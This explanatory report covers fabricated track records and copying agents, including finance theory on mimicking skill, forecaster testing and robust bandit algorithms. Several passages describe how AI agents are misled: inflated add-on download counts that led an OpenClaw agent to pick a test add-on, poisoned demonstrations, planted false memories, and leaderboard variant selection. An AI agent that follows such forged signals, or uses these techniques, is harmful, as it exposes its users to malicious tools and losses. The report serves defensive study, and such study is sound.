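# Fabricated track records and the AI agents that copy them

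## How an agent that copies success can be deceived

A track record is the visible history of someone's results, such as a trader's profits, a tipster's past predictions, or the download count of a piece of software. A fabricated record is one that somebody has arranged to suggest competence they lack or will not use to benefit the people relying on it. Swindlers have long used such records to deceive people. The records now matter for AI too, because some software agents choose what to do by copying whoever seems to have done well. They repeat a profitable trader's orders, take other agents' recommendations, or imitate stored examples of finished tasks. In this report, a copier is any person or software agent that does this, and its leader is the agent, account or demonstrator it follows.

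### Why copying pays

Copying saves an agent the effort of finding things out alone. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies trial and error, gives a way to measure that effort. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy, a rule giving the probability of each available action in each situation. The agent's goal is to find the policy that collects the most reward over the long run (Chelărescu, 2021, *Deception in Social Learning*).

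The simplest version of the problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. An agent faces several options, or arms, and each pays out with a fixed probability that the agent can estimate only by trying it. *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2020) gives the example of a diner choosing among restaurants. Every dinner at a mediocre restaurant teaches the diner something but uses up an evening that could have gone better elsewhere. Regret is the total reward a learner loses over time compared with always choosing the best option. If the best restaurant pleases the diner 80 percent of the time and another does so 60 percent of the time, each visit to the second adds 0.2 to the regret. After twenty such visits, the diner can expect to have had four fewer good dinners.

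The regret of a diner who explores K restaurants alone grows over T dinners roughly as K log(T)/Δ, where Δ is the gap in quality between the best restaurant and the others. When n honest diners tell one another their current favourites, each tests only a few places, and the name of the best one spreads by recommendation. Regret per diner falls to roughly (K/n) log(T)/Δ. With 100 restaurants and 20 diners, the factor multiplying log(T)/Δ drops from 100 to 5.

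Exploration can be dangerous as well as slow, as when a self-driving car tries out manoeuvres in traffic. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021) note in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that humans and animals copy most when learning alone is difficult or unsafe, and that they prefer to copy individuals who seem successful. A visible sign of past success that attracts copiers is called a prestige cue. But an agent that copies instead of exploring misses the evidence it would have gathered first-hand, so it has to rely on someone else's record.

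### Three ways of copying

The most direct way to copy success is to mirror actions as they happen. In copy trading, an investor picks a lead trader and a platform repeats that trader's orders in the investor's own account. *Online Imitative Trading Practices* (2025), a report by IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, describes platforms that display prestige cues such as a lead trader's profits and losses, leaderboard position and number of copiers. Trades often open and close without the copier knowing about each one. Some brokers also offer AI-based algorithms as lead traders, so the leader may not be human. The copier's only real decision is whom to follow. Even when the leader is honest, copiers do not get exactly the same results, because their combined orders move the price and some of them buy higher and sell lower than the leader did.

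A copier can also follow advice or observed behaviour while still learning from its own rewards, as do the diners who swap recommendations and software agents that learn to follow experts moving around in the same environment. Such a copier can learn to stop following a leader if doing so brings low reward. Chelărescu points out that this safeguard is weaker when agents can reward one another directly, as some recent algorithms allow in order to encourage cooperation. The copier's total reward is then the environment's reward plus whatever the other agents give it, so a deceiver that can give rewards can tamper with the signal the copier would use to detect it.

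In the remaining case, the copier learns from stored demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of situations and actions. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains an agent to predict which action the expert took in a given situation. A developer usually chooses the tasks, finds the experts and collects the recordings. Ndousse and colleagues describe the resulting agents as brittle outside the recorded situations. Agents built on language models do something similar without retraining when they save records of finished tasks and look up the most similar ones as examples for the next job. An attacker can poison stored demonstrations long before an agent acts on them, by adding or altering data so that an agent learning from it behaves as the attacker wants.

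### Four ways to fabricate a record

One method is to run many accounts and show only the lucky ones. Suppose 1,024 accounts each guess the results of ten coin flips. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so on average one account will. The owner advertises that account, whose history is accurate, and hides the other 1,023. If the accounts guess independently, there is about a 37 percent chance that none of them is perfect. The owner can guarantee a perfect account by giving every account a different sequence of guesses, because the 1,024 accounts then cover every possible outcome of ten flips.

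Confidence tricksters do this with people instead of accounts. *Predictions About the Prediction Scam* (Pun, Parsons and colleagues, 2008) describes a scammer who tells half of 32 people that a team will win and the other half that it will lose, drops whoever got the wrong prediction, and repeats. After three rounds, four people have seen only correct forecasts, and the scammer offers to sell them the next one. To automate the scheme, the scammer would put all the predictions into a single e-mail, so that one message convinces a lucky recipient. That recipient can verify that the forecasts arrived before the events but cannot see the e-mails sent to other people.

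The Economist's *False hope* (2015) describes a promoter who sends out 100,000 stock tips and after ten weeks has about 98 people who have received only correct ones. To each of them, the chance that luck explains the record looks like one in a thousand. That figure is misleading because it would be right only for a forecaster chosen before the ten weeks began, whereas the scheme is certain to leave somebody with a perfect record.

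Legitimate businesses select in the same way. Fund companies start several funds privately and open some of them to the public after a trial period. *Mutual Fund Incubation* (Evans, 2010) found that funds in incubation beat other funds by 3.5 percent after adjustment for risk and drew more money when they opened, but the outperformance then disappeared. *Watch Out for Fairy Tale Returns* (Darden) describes a firm that incubated a dozen or so funds, publicised one with a 30 percent return, and took in over $2 billion, after which performance was mediocre. AI developers have done something comparable on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta tested there before it released Llama 4, under a policy that let a few companies withhold scores they did not like. Those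 models had real abilities, so this kind of selection inflates a record rather than inventing one.

A single account is enough to hide the risk of a rare large loss. *The Hedge Fund Game* shows how a trader with no skill can use options to reproduce a skilled trader's returns with high probability, while running a small risk of ruin. An option is a contract that pays its holder if a price moves far enough. The seller collects a fee now and owes a large sum in the unlikely event that the price moves that far. Suppose a fund earns its returns from such fees and has a 1 percent chance of collapse each month. Its chance of surviving two years is 0.99^24, or about 79 percent. Until it collapses, its record shows steady gains but not the risk behind them, and customers pay for those gains as if they came from skill.

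Wash trading means trading with oneself through several accounts to simulate demand or profit. Say a trader owns accounts A and B. A buys an obscure token for one dollar and sells it to B for two. A's public history now shows that it doubled its money, B holds a loss that nobody looks at, and the owner has lost only the fees. Wash trading can also make an asset look popular. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes bots that repeatedly buy and sell identical amounts of a coin. Download counts can be inflated in a similar way. According to The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot Moltbot*, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a harmless stand-in for a malicious add-on to an AI assistant and requested it repeatedly until the counter passed 4,000. The registry did not check for repeat downloads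 by the same person. Developers in seven countries then installed the add-on.

The easiest method is a false label of success, because it requires no results. TechSpot's *Polymarket paid influencers to fake winning bets* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Polymarket, a betting platform, paid at least ten influencers to post videos in which they pretended to win. Software agents fall for false labels too. *Hijacking trust*, by the security company Silverfort, explains that in March 2026 the company found a flaw in a registry of add-ons for OpenClaw, the same assistant under a later name. The flaw let anyone raise an add-on's download count without real downloads, and Silverfort's researchers used it to move their own test add-on to first place in its category. When they asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a tool for e-mail and calendar tasks, it picked theirs and gave the high score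 as its reason. The registry's developers fixed the flaw in under a day. If an agent learns from its own files, an attacker can also plant false memories of tasks it completed successfully.

### The stages of an attack

An attacker first has to build the record, and how hard that is depends on the method. In the coin-flip scheme, each additional flip doubles the number of accounts needed, so a perfect run of twenty takes about a million accounts. A long record therefore offers some protection if opening an account costs money or requires an identity check, but very little if a script can open accounts for almost nothing. A false label takes no more effort to write for a large success than for a small one.

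Next, the record has to reach copiers. Leaderboards and search rankings do most of the promotion without further action by the attacker, because they sort by the numbers the attacker has produced. When a platform displays how many followers a leader has, early copiers also become a prestige cue for later ones.

How the attacker then profits depends on what the copier does. If copiers mirror trades, the leader can buy a thinly traded asset at 1.00, let the copiers' orders push the price to 1.30, and sell to them. The copiers are left with an asset few others want, while the leader's page shows another 30 percent gain, so their losses improve the leader's record. In other cases the attacker wants to influence the copier's behaviour rather than take its money. Silverfort's add-on ran about 3,900 times in six days, in more than 50 cities. Its makers had it send back only a user name and a domain,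 but it could have done far more harm each time.

Finally, the attacker must choose whether to keep or replace the leader's identity. If accounts are easy to create, the attacker can abandon a leader that copiers no longer trust and promote another whose record looks good by luck. If a good record is hard to build, or the attack itself improves it, keeping the identity makes more sense, and the leader may behave well for long periods to retain its followers. A blocklist therefore works mainly against attackers who have invested in one identity, since those with many spare accounts can switch to another.

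### Luck and betrayal

A fabricated record can be identical, entry by entry, to an honest one. If 1,024 unrelated people each guess ten coin flips, on average one of them will get every flip right without deceiving anyone. A leaderboard that ranks by results will put that person first, and an agent that copies the leader will make the same mistake as the victim of a scam. Copying a fabricator can be more harmful, because the fabricator can choose its next action to hurt whoever copies it, while a lucky leader's next guesses are merely average.

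When a competent leader turns hostile, the record is genuine and the copier judges the skill correctly, but wrongly assumes that the leader will keep using it in a way that benefits the copier. In a mild form, which IOSCO lists among the risks of copy trading, lead traders change strategy without notice. Vial and colleagues consider a harsher form, in which "deceitful" agents recommend good options until others believe them and bad ones afterwards. Whether such a record counts as fabricated depends on when the hostile intention arose. It does if the leader gave good advice in order to be believed later, but not if the leader sold the account to a crook or found a better-paying sponsor. A copier who sees only the history cannot tell these cases apart.

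### Four views on what a copier can rely on

Researchers in finance, learning theory, computer security and blockchain markets have each studied part of this problem. They seldom respond to one another, so the disagreement between them is inferred from what each group assumes. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* supports the view that results alone cannot prove skill, because unskilled managers can game any pay scheme based only on performance. Vial and colleagues assume that a copier's own experience of following advice is enough for it to learn, over time, whom to ignore. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) identify the weak point as agents' imitation of stored successes without provenance, meaning evidence of who produced a record and how. This implies that a copier should demand proof of origin before it imitates anything. Luo and colleagues look for behavioural signatures,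 which are patterns in an account's activity that help distinguish real success from fabricated success.

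## The view that results alone cannot prove skill

*The Hedge Fund Game*, a working paper by the statistician Dean Foster and the economist Peyton Young, makes one of the strongest cases against trusting results. It was later published as *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*. Hedge funds suit the argument because many of them tell investors their returns but not how they produced them. Foster and Young prove that a manager with no skill can match any record of good returns, with a probability that depends only on how good the record is. The manager does not need to know how a skilled rival earns those returns.

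### How the mimicry works

Suppose a safe asset, such as a government bond, pays a fixed return. A fund's factor for a year is the factor by which it beats the bond, so a fund that beats it by 5 percent has a factor of 1.05. A manager is unskilled if, whatever has happened so far, no strategy available to them has an expected factor above 1. By the theorem, for any target series of yearly factors x1, x2, ..., xT that are all at least 1, an unskilled manager has a strategy that produces exactly that series with probability at least 1/(x1 × x2 × ... × xT).

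The proof begins with a single year and a target factor x. The manager has w dollars in bonds and sells q options, each of which pays its buyer one dollar if a stock index ends below a chosen level on a chosen date. If each option sells for v dollars, the manager collects vq dollars and puts them in bonds too. Interest hardly matters because the options run for such a short time. The manager sells as many options as the fund could cover if they all paid out, so w + vq = q, which gives q = w/(1 − v).

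A lower index level makes the option cheaper, so the manager can pick a level at which v = 1 − 1/x, which gives q = wx. The fund now holds wx dollars. If the index falls below the chosen level, the fund owes all of that money to the option buyers. Otherwise the options expire worthless and the fund has grown by exactly the factor x.

The chance of ruin is at most v because the option's price overstates the chance of a fall. Stocks tend to grow faster than bonds, but the standard formula prices an option as if the index grew only at the bond rate. The fund therefore survives each year with probability at least 1 − v, which equals 1/x, and multiplying these probabilities over T years gives the theorem. A similar argument works when the benchmark is itself risky, such as a stock index.

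Suppose the manager of a $100 million fund wants to show an excess return of 5 percent a year for ten years. The option price has to be 1 − 1/1.05, or about 4.8 cents. In the first year the manager sells 105 million options, collects $5 million, and holds $105 million against a possible debt of the same size. The chance of surviving the year is at least 1/1.05, or about 95 percent, and the chance of surviving all ten is at least 1/1.05^10, or about 61 percent. If 100 unskilled managers tried this independently, about 61 would have ten perfect years. A record of 10 percent a year is harder to fake, but the chance of succeeding is still 38.6 percent.

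The investors gain nothing on average. A surviving fund is worth 1.63 times what bonds alone would have paid, and 61 percent of 1.63 is 1. The manager does gain, because hedge funds commonly charge about 2 percent of assets a year plus 20 percent of the excess return. Foster and Young calculate the fees for a $100 million fund that appears to beat a 5 percent bond by 10 percent a year. Over ten years, a skilled manager would earn more than $80 million and an unskilled one could expect more than $40 million.

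### Why changing the pay does not help

*The Hedge Fund Game* examines the usual proposals meant to fix contracts that pay for good years and ignore ruin. One is a high-water mark, which allows a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous peak. This rule never affects the mimic's fund, because the fund reaches a new peak every year until it collapses.

Postponing the bonus until the fund closes makes the mimic less likely to collect it, but the bonus is larger by then. In the 5 percent example, ignoring bond interest and the yearly fee, a surviving fund grows from $100 million to about $163 million. A 20 percent bonus on the gain is $12.6 million, so a mimic with a 61 percent chance of surviving can expect $7.7 million. A manager who dislikes this gamble can run several funds under different names, each making independent bets, and be fairly sure that some will pay a bonus. A clawback,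 which takes back earlier bonuses after a collapse, has much the same effect as paying them late, and the published version reaches the same conclusion about clawbacks.

Another proposal is to make managers invest their own money in the fund. A mimic's stake has the same expected value in the fund as in bonds, and the fees from everyone else's money are still profit. The mimic can also cancel the risk to the stake by taking an opposite position elsewhere.

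Investors could penalize failure by requiring a deposit that they keep if the fund collapses, but this would deter a skilled manager as much as a mimic. The skilled manager gives up the 5 percent they could have earned by investing the deposit themselves. If a successful year earns a fee of $1, they will accept any deposit below $20, since 5 percent of $20 is $1. The mimic collects the $1 with probability 20/21 and loses the deposit with probability 1/21, so the mimic's limit is also $20.

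In general, a deposit that keeps out risk-neutral mimics also keeps out the skilled managers they imitate. Let φ be the fee, δ the deposit, and X the product of all the target factors. The skilled manager takes part if φ > δ(X − 1), and the mimic takes part if φ/X > δ(1 − 1/X). Multiplying the second inequality by X gives the first, so the two conditions are equivalent.

Foster and Young conclude that skilled managers must show more than their returns, and recommend disclosing strategies and giving investors verifiable risk information. Two funds that both report 5 percent returns look identical on an account statement, but a list of positions would show that one of them owes $105 million if the index falls. Skilled managers have a reason to disclose this, because repeated collapses may drive investors away from both good and bad funds if they cannot tell them apart. Disclosure is only a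 partial answer, because a manager can disguise the option sales with more complicated trades, and somebody has to understand the positions. Public blockchains provide part of this disclosure by letting anyone read an account's trades.

*The Tried-Stone Scheme and a Million-Dollar Bet* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2016) replies directly to this view with a scheme in which managers compete for one another's deposits. Two managers each put money into a pool, and the one with the higher return gets back a larger share. Suppose one manager earns 5 percent for certain and the other is a mimic who shows 5 percent returns until he is ruined. For each dollar deposited, the skilled manager gives up 5 cents of investment income but wins 2.5 cents on average from the mimic. The mimic gives up no income but loses 2.5 cents on average. The deposit therefore costs each of them 2.5 cents per dollar, but the skilled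 manager expects a slightly higher fee, so a deposit of the right size drives out only the mimic.

But the right deposit is hard to find. For a basic fee of 0.5 percent, Lagziel and Lehrer propose a deposit of 20 cents for every dollar managed. By their formula, a deposit below 19.5 cents lets both managers in, and one above 20.5 cents keeps both out. The investor therefore has to know roughly how good the managers are before testing them. The scheme also assumes that nobody can more than double the money in one period and that a skilled manager will compete. Still, the scheme shows that the impossibility depends on judging each manager separately.

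### How long an honest record has to be

Even when nobody is cheating, skill takes a long time to show. Suppose a skilled manager beats the benchmark by 5 percent a year on average, with a volatility (the standard deviation of yearly returns) of 15 percent. The usual test divides the average excess return by its standard error, which is 15/√T percent after T independent years. The resulting t-statistic is on average (5/15) × √T, and researchers commonly look for a value of about 2. The expected value is only about 1.05 after ten years and takes 36 years to reach 2. Even then, the manager has only about an even chance of passing, because 2 is the average result. Monthly returns do not speed this up, because they give twelve times as many observations but each is noisier relative to its mean, and the two effects cancel.

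The t-test also assumes that the record fairly reflects the risks, but a mimic deliberately hides them. *A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) shows how badly the test can fail, using an imaginary fund that holds a stock index and sells options twice a year, adding 2 percent each time in exchange for about a 2 percent chance of ruin. The fund's t-statistic was 17, compared with 3.9 for Berkshire Hathaway, the company run for decades by the investor Warren Buffett.

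Their own test measures how much a fund has grown after subtracting the safe return and the part explained by the market. To reject luck at the 5 percent level, it requires twentyfold growth, which takes about 61 years at a steady 5 percent a year. Measured this way, an unskilled manager's fund starts at 1, cannot fall below zero and has an expected value of at most 1. Its chance of reaching 20 is therefore at most one in twenty, since otherwise the average would exceed 1. A mimic can reach 20 with exactly that probability, so a lower threshold would let more mimics through.

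Foster and colleagues also offer a more sensitive version, which applies the test to a hypothetical portfolio that holds the fund with borrowed money. Even with the ideal amount of borrowing, their formula only shortens the wait to about 54 years for the manager with 15 percent volatility. Under this version, a company without skill would have a probability of at most 0.00095 of producing a record as good as Berkshire's. But people discuss Berkshire because it did so well. If it was the best of 500 stocks, the standard correction multiplies that probability by 500, giving 0.475, which is no evidence of skill. Someone choosing the top account on a trading platform should make the same correction but cannot, because outsiders don't know how many losing accounts its owner has hidden.

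The date on which somebody judges the record matters too. In another of their examples, a fund doubles its exposure to the US stock market from 1926 to mid-1968 and then bets against the market just as heavily until 2010. Its returns over the whole period appear unrelated to the market, but by its peak in mid-1968 it had grown 226-fold, which would look like overwhelming evidence of skill to anyone who judged it then. The test therefore uses the value on a date fixed in advance. Copiers rarely have that protection, since leaders tend to advertise when their records look best.

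### Forecasters who know nothing

The mimicking manager needs a market in which to sell options, but research on testing forecasters reaches a similar conclusion without one. Foster and Vohra (2011) review this work in *Calibration*. It began with calibration, a popular standard for judging weather forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if, over a long period, it rains on 30 percent of the days for which they forecast a 30 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other number they use.

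Calibration is a weak standard. If wet and dry days alternate, a forecaster who gives a 50 percent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who predicts each day correctly. A forecaster who says 90 percent before each wet day and 10 percent before each dry day is miscalibrated, although these forecasts are far more useful than a constant 50 percent.

In 1998 Foster and Vohra proved that a person who knows nothing about the weather can be almost certain of becoming calibrated, whatever the weather does, by choosing forecasts partly at random. The proof treats forecasting as a game against Nature, in which the forecaster tries to keep the calibration error small and Nature tries to make it large. If the forecaster knew Nature's strategy, including any dice Nature rolls, they could calculate the true chance of rain each day, announce it rounded to the nearest permitted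 number, and end up with a small error. Under the minimax theorem, which applies to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, moving first is no disadvantage if players may randomise. The forecaster therefore has a randomised strategy that works just as well without knowing Nature's. The forecaster has to randomise because Nature could defeat predictable forecasts by sending rain whenever the forecast is below 50 percent and sunshine otherwise.

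Stricter tests do not remove the problem. A tester could check calibration separately on even days, on days after rain, or on any list of patterns that a computer could recognise, and an ignorant forecaster could still pass. The economist Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that this holds for any test that gives its result after a fixed number of periods and is very likely to pass anyone who reports the true probabilities, whatever they are. An ignorant forecaster who knows such a test can pass it with the same high probability. The proof uses the same game. The test has to pass a forecaster who reports the truth about any possible process, so the forecaster has a good reply to anything Nature might do, and therefore has a randomised strategy that works whatever Nature does. Foster and Vohra explain that keeping the test secret does not help much, because choosing secretly among good tests amounts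 to using one good test that involves chance.

Sandroni and Wojciech Olszewski extended the result to tests that can run indefinitely, as long as the tests use only the forecasts actually made and the events that followed. Their paper *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) describes a test that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure to pass. It requires the forecaster to submit a complete theory, including what it would have predicted if events had gone differently, which a track record does not show.

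An expert who knows the true probabilities can pass a calibration test and still mislead people. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies an informed expert who wants to influence the listener as much as possible without failing the test. Suppose a token has an 80 percent chance of rising on half of all days and a 40 percent chance on the other half, and a copier buys whenever the forecast is at least 60 percent. An expert who forecasts 60 percent every day is calibrated, since the token rises on 60 percent of days. But the copier now buys every day instead of only on the 80 percent days, so an expert who earns a commission on each purchase makes more money.

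### Tests that can succeed

As with the pooled deposits, comparing experts changes the result. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008) considers two forecasters, one of whom knows the true probabilities. The test compares the probabilities that the two forecasters gave to the observed events. If it rains on 70 days out of 100, a forecaster who always said 70 percent gave those events about 3,700 times the probability that one who always said 50 percent did. The tester can fix in advance the number of periods needed for any desired accuracy. An ignorant forecaster can hedge against every possible process, but hedging does not beat a rival who knows the actual one.

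Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, check calibration on the days when the experts gave a particular combination of forecasts. If one expert forecasts a 40 percent chance of rain and the other 30 percent on the same days, the frequency of rain cannot match both. An expert who knows the truth is certain to pass in the long run. An ignorant expert fails unless the true process belongs to a set that is small in a technical sense.

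These tests are much weaker if nobody is informed. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that ignorant forecasters can then pass a comparative test independently of one another, if the test is designed never to reject the truth. Feinberg and Stewart avoided this problem with a stricter version that sometimes rejects a true expert. Two ignorant forecasters can almost never both pass it unless they coordinate their random choices, in which case they can act as one forecaster and fool the test.

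Copiers usually see a leader's decisions instead of forecasts, and they see outcomes only for the decisions the leader made. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, asks whether an observer can still tell who knows more, a decision maker or an adviser whose suggestions nobody tries when they differ from the decision maker's choices. The observer scores each round and judges by the average. Some scoring rule identifies the better-informed one in the long run if the two choose at the same time, but no scoring rule works in general if one responds to the other's choice.

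Even when a scoring rule can identify the better-informed party, a decision maker who wants to win the comparison may choose options that score well over those that do the most good. Babichenko proves that, with two options, no scoring rule that identifies the better-informed party can guarantee more than half of the best achievable benefit, and choosing at random already achieves half.

Another way to make testing work is to limit the theories an expert may propose. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, admit only theories that allow an expert to learn from data and eventually make sharp predictions. The expert must name a date by which this will happen, and the tester then checks the predictions. An informed expert passes, but an ignorant one has no sure way to do so. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*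 (2013) does something similar for processes in which the order of events does not affect their probability, such as repeated tosses of a coin of unknown bias. These tests are reliable only when the restriction holds, and a market that changes because people copy the leader is unlikely to satisfy either one.

Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, gives the tester initial beliefs about the process and tests the expert against them. The test will probably separate informed from ignorant experts, but it rejects even an informed expert when the tester would soon have learned the probabilities without help. This mistake is reasonable for a copier, which had little need of a leader in those cases.

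In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) define expertise as the ability to find things out. Suppose an expert can run a study that helps predict which of two outcomes will occur, and a charlatan cannot. A contract pays an adviser $45 to name the outcome they think less likely, but they must pay a $100 penalty if it happens. A charlatan who thinks both outcomes equally likely expects to lose $5 and declines. If the study cuts the chance of the penalty from 50 percent to 37.5 percent, an expert with the same initial belief expects to gain $7.50 minus the cost of the study. A charlatan who feels confident about one outcome may still accept, and Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can attract every expert and also deter charlatans regardless of their beliefs.

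### What changes when the copier is software

The fund argument's central assumption is that the copier sees results but not risks. This holds for any software that picks traders to copy from a table of returns. The method also works without options. On a betting platform, a trader can buy contracts at 95 cents that pay a dollar if a very likely event happens. If the price is fair, each win earns about 5.3 percent, and the chance of ten wins in a row is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. A program that ranks traders by their share of winning bets would place this trader near the top.

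The argument applies only where someone without skill can produce a good record by taking bets at fair odds, which is not possible in an exam. Someone who guesses the answers to twenty questions, each with four choices, will get them all right about once in a trillion attempts. A perfect score on new questions is therefore strong evidence of ability, if the marking is honest and there are not too many guessers. The same is true of a coding agent that solves hard problems it has not seen before. Such results prove ability only if nobody has tampered with the scores, and they do not prove good intentions. Foster and Young similarly grant that the copier's returns are real.

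Software can also produce evidence faster. The 36 years apply to a manager whose average excess return is a third of the volatility. A trading program that makes many small, independent bets might have an excess return three times its volatility, and would then reach a t-statistic of 2 in about five months. But the program has to stay the same throughout, and its owner can replace it overnight. A high t-statistic also doesn't rule out a hidden risk of ruin.

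The results about pay apply less well here. They describe leaders who want fees, but a leader who plans to sell to its own copiers at a higher price does not care how the contract divides the profits. A deposit larger than the gain from the attack could deter such a leader, but a platform would have to collect it in advance and recognise the attack when it happened.

The forecasting results assume that the forecaster knows the test, which is realistic when software ranks forecasters by a fixed, published rule. They also assume unlimited computing power. Foster and Vohra describe a simple test, devised by Vohra and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, and there is no known fast way to do that on ordinary computers. If the leader is a program, a copier may be able to run it on situations that never occurred and see predictions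 that an ordinary track record lacks. This works only if the owner allows it and provides the same program that will later give the advice.

Tests that compare leaders require at least one informed leader, and their guarantees weaken when the others collude. On a platform where one person can open a thousand accounts, that person can coordinate the forecasts from all of them, and there may be no honest expert among the candidates.

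## The view that a copier can learn whom to trust from its own rewards

The results on fund managers and forecasters concern an observer who judges a record from outside. A copier that acts on a leader's advice can also use its own rewards to judge the leader, without knowing who the leader is or why the advice was bad. Vial and colleagues make the strongest formal case for relying on these rewards. In their bandit model, n honest agents and m malicious ones recommend options to one another, and the guarantee holds whatever the malicious agents do.

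### How the blocking rule works

Each honest agent permanently tests a small share of the K options, so that somebody is sure to try the best one. With 100 options and 20 honest agents, a share can be as small as five. The agent also keeps two temporary places for options that others recommend. It then repeats these steps, in phases that grow longer over time:

1. Choose among the seven current options. The agent takes each option's average reward so far and adds a bonus, √(α log(t)/s), where t is the current round, s is the number of times it has tried the option, and α is a constant. It picks the option with the highest total, so it sometimes returns to options it has rarely tried.
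2. At the end of the phase, note which option it chose most often. This is its current favourite.
3. Check the previous recommendation. If the recommended option is not the favourite, ignore whoever recommended it from the current time t until time t².
4. Ask a random agent, among those it is not ignoring, for a new recommendation. Honest agents name their own favourite and malicious agents can name anything.
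5. Unless it already has the recommended option, put it in place of the less-used temporary one, and start the next phase.

If an adviser gives bad advice in round 10, the agent ignores that adviser until round 100. If the advice in round 100 is also bad, the agent ignores the adviser until round 10,000, and if it is bad again then, until round 100 million. From round 10 on, a persistent liar therefore gets only three chances to mislead this agent before round 100 million.

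The early blocks are short because honest agents make mistakes too. For roughly the first 1/Δ² rounds, where Δ is again the gap in average reward between the best two options, luck can easily make the wrong option look best. If Δ is 0.1, that is about 100 rounds. An honest agent that recommends a bad option in round 50 can give advice again in round 2,500, when it probably knows better.

### The cost of one liar

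A learner needs about log(T)/Δ² tries over T rounds to reject an option that is worse than the best one by Δ. Each try loses Δ on average, so the option adds about log(T)/Δ to the learner's regret. With a gap of 0.2 and 10,000 rounds, the learner needs about 230 tries and loses 46. With a gap of 0.1, it needs about 920 tries and loses 92, because similar options are harder to tell apart. An agent learning on its own incurs such a loss for almost every one of the K options.

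Vial and colleagues prove that if honest agents never block anyone, a single malicious agent can remove the benefit of cooperation just by recommending options at random. Each honest agent keeps asking it for advice now and then, so every bad option eventually comes back, and the honest agent has to keep testing it. Regret again grows as K log(T)/Δ, however many honest agents there are.

With blocking, regret grows as (m + K/n) log(T)/Δ. The K/n term comes from the agent's own share of the options, and the m term comes from the few bad options that each malicious agent can still force it to test. With K = 100, n = 20 and m = 5, the factor m + K/n is 10, compared with 100 for an agent learning alone.

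These factors ignore constants. If every bad option has the same gap, the theorem's full formula gives 27 for the blocking agent and 99 for the solitary one. By the same formula, cooperation still helps in the long run with up to 28 malicious agents, more than the number of honest ones. Cooperation can help even when most agents are malicious because the copier tests recommendations instead of counting votes. With more than 28 malicious agents, the bound is the same as for learning alone.

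Early blocks are too short to stop the liars, so the proof assumes that until time T^(1/K) the liars make the honest agent test all K options. The lost reward is about K log(T^(1/K))/Δ, which equals log(T)/Δ, the same as the loss from testing one option over the full T rounds. After that, a liar can give bad advice only at times T^(1/K), T^(2/K), T^(4/K) and so on, which allows at most seven occasions when K is 100. A tighter argument removes even this dependence on K.

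The theorem also allows for some initial regret that does not grow with T. The proved limit on this regret is enormous, so the guarantee gives little information about the first few thousand rounds. In simulations with 100 options, 25 honest agents and 10 malicious ones, however, blocking cut regret to less than half that of the version without blocking. This held even when the malicious agents could see everything and always recommended whichever bad option the copier had tested least.

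Other methods pool the agents' data, and these do need an honest majority. *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (Hu, Wang and Chen, 2025) proposes an algorithm in which each agent collects its neighbours' average rewards for an option, discards the highest and lowest, and averages the rest. The designer has to know an upper limit α, below one half, on the share of malicious neighbours. The regret bound contains the factor 1/(1 − 2α), which is 2 when α is 25 percent and 10 when α is 45 percent. An attacker who can open accounts for free can easily exceed any such limit.

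Cheap accounts weaken blocking too, although less abruptly, because every new name that a blocked liar adopts adds one to m.

### Leaders who build trust and then betray it

Under this rule, an agent that gives good advice for a long time and then turns hostile gains nothing from its good record, because the copier decides whom to block using only the latest recommendation and the current time. If the agent turns hostile in round 1,000, the copier ignores it until round 1,000,000.

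The betrayal also does limited damage. The new recommendation replaces only the worse of the copier's two temporary options, and the permanent ones stay in place. The copier returns to the best option once the bad one has performed poorly for long enough. Vial and colleagues suspect that no algorithm could avoid a loss that grows in proportion to m, because malicious agents can behave exactly like honest ones until late. Blocking them sooner would mean blocking honest agents too.

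A copier can have limited losses and still not know whether a well-behaved leader is safe. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, study a team in which some members are secretly compromised and can replace their own part of the team's planned action. The learner sees the plan and the rewards, but not what anyone actually did. They construct two situations with identical rewards, and in both the learner loses nothing compared with the best result it could guarantee. Yet in at least one of them, the total harm it risks from the worst possible attack grows in proportion to the number of rounds. For example, if one of two helpers is compromised but has behaved well so far, the learner cannot tell from past rewards which one to avoid.

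### When agents hear only from their neighbours

The original theorem assumes that every agent can ask every other. *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2022) shows that the same blocking rule can fail badly when agents hear only from their neighbours. In the paper's example, the honest agents are connected in a line, so news of the best option has to pass from one to the next, and all of them also hear from one malicious agent.

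The weakness is that honest agents can block one another. An honest agent can recommend only an option it is already trying. If its neighbour has better ones, the recommendation does badly and the neighbour blocks the agent. The malicious agent can exploit this to keep breaking the line. News of the best option may take on the order of e^(e^(n/3)) rounds to reach the far end, where n is the number of honest agents. For 15 honest agents this is about 10^64 rounds, and until then the last agent loses almost as much as if it never learned.

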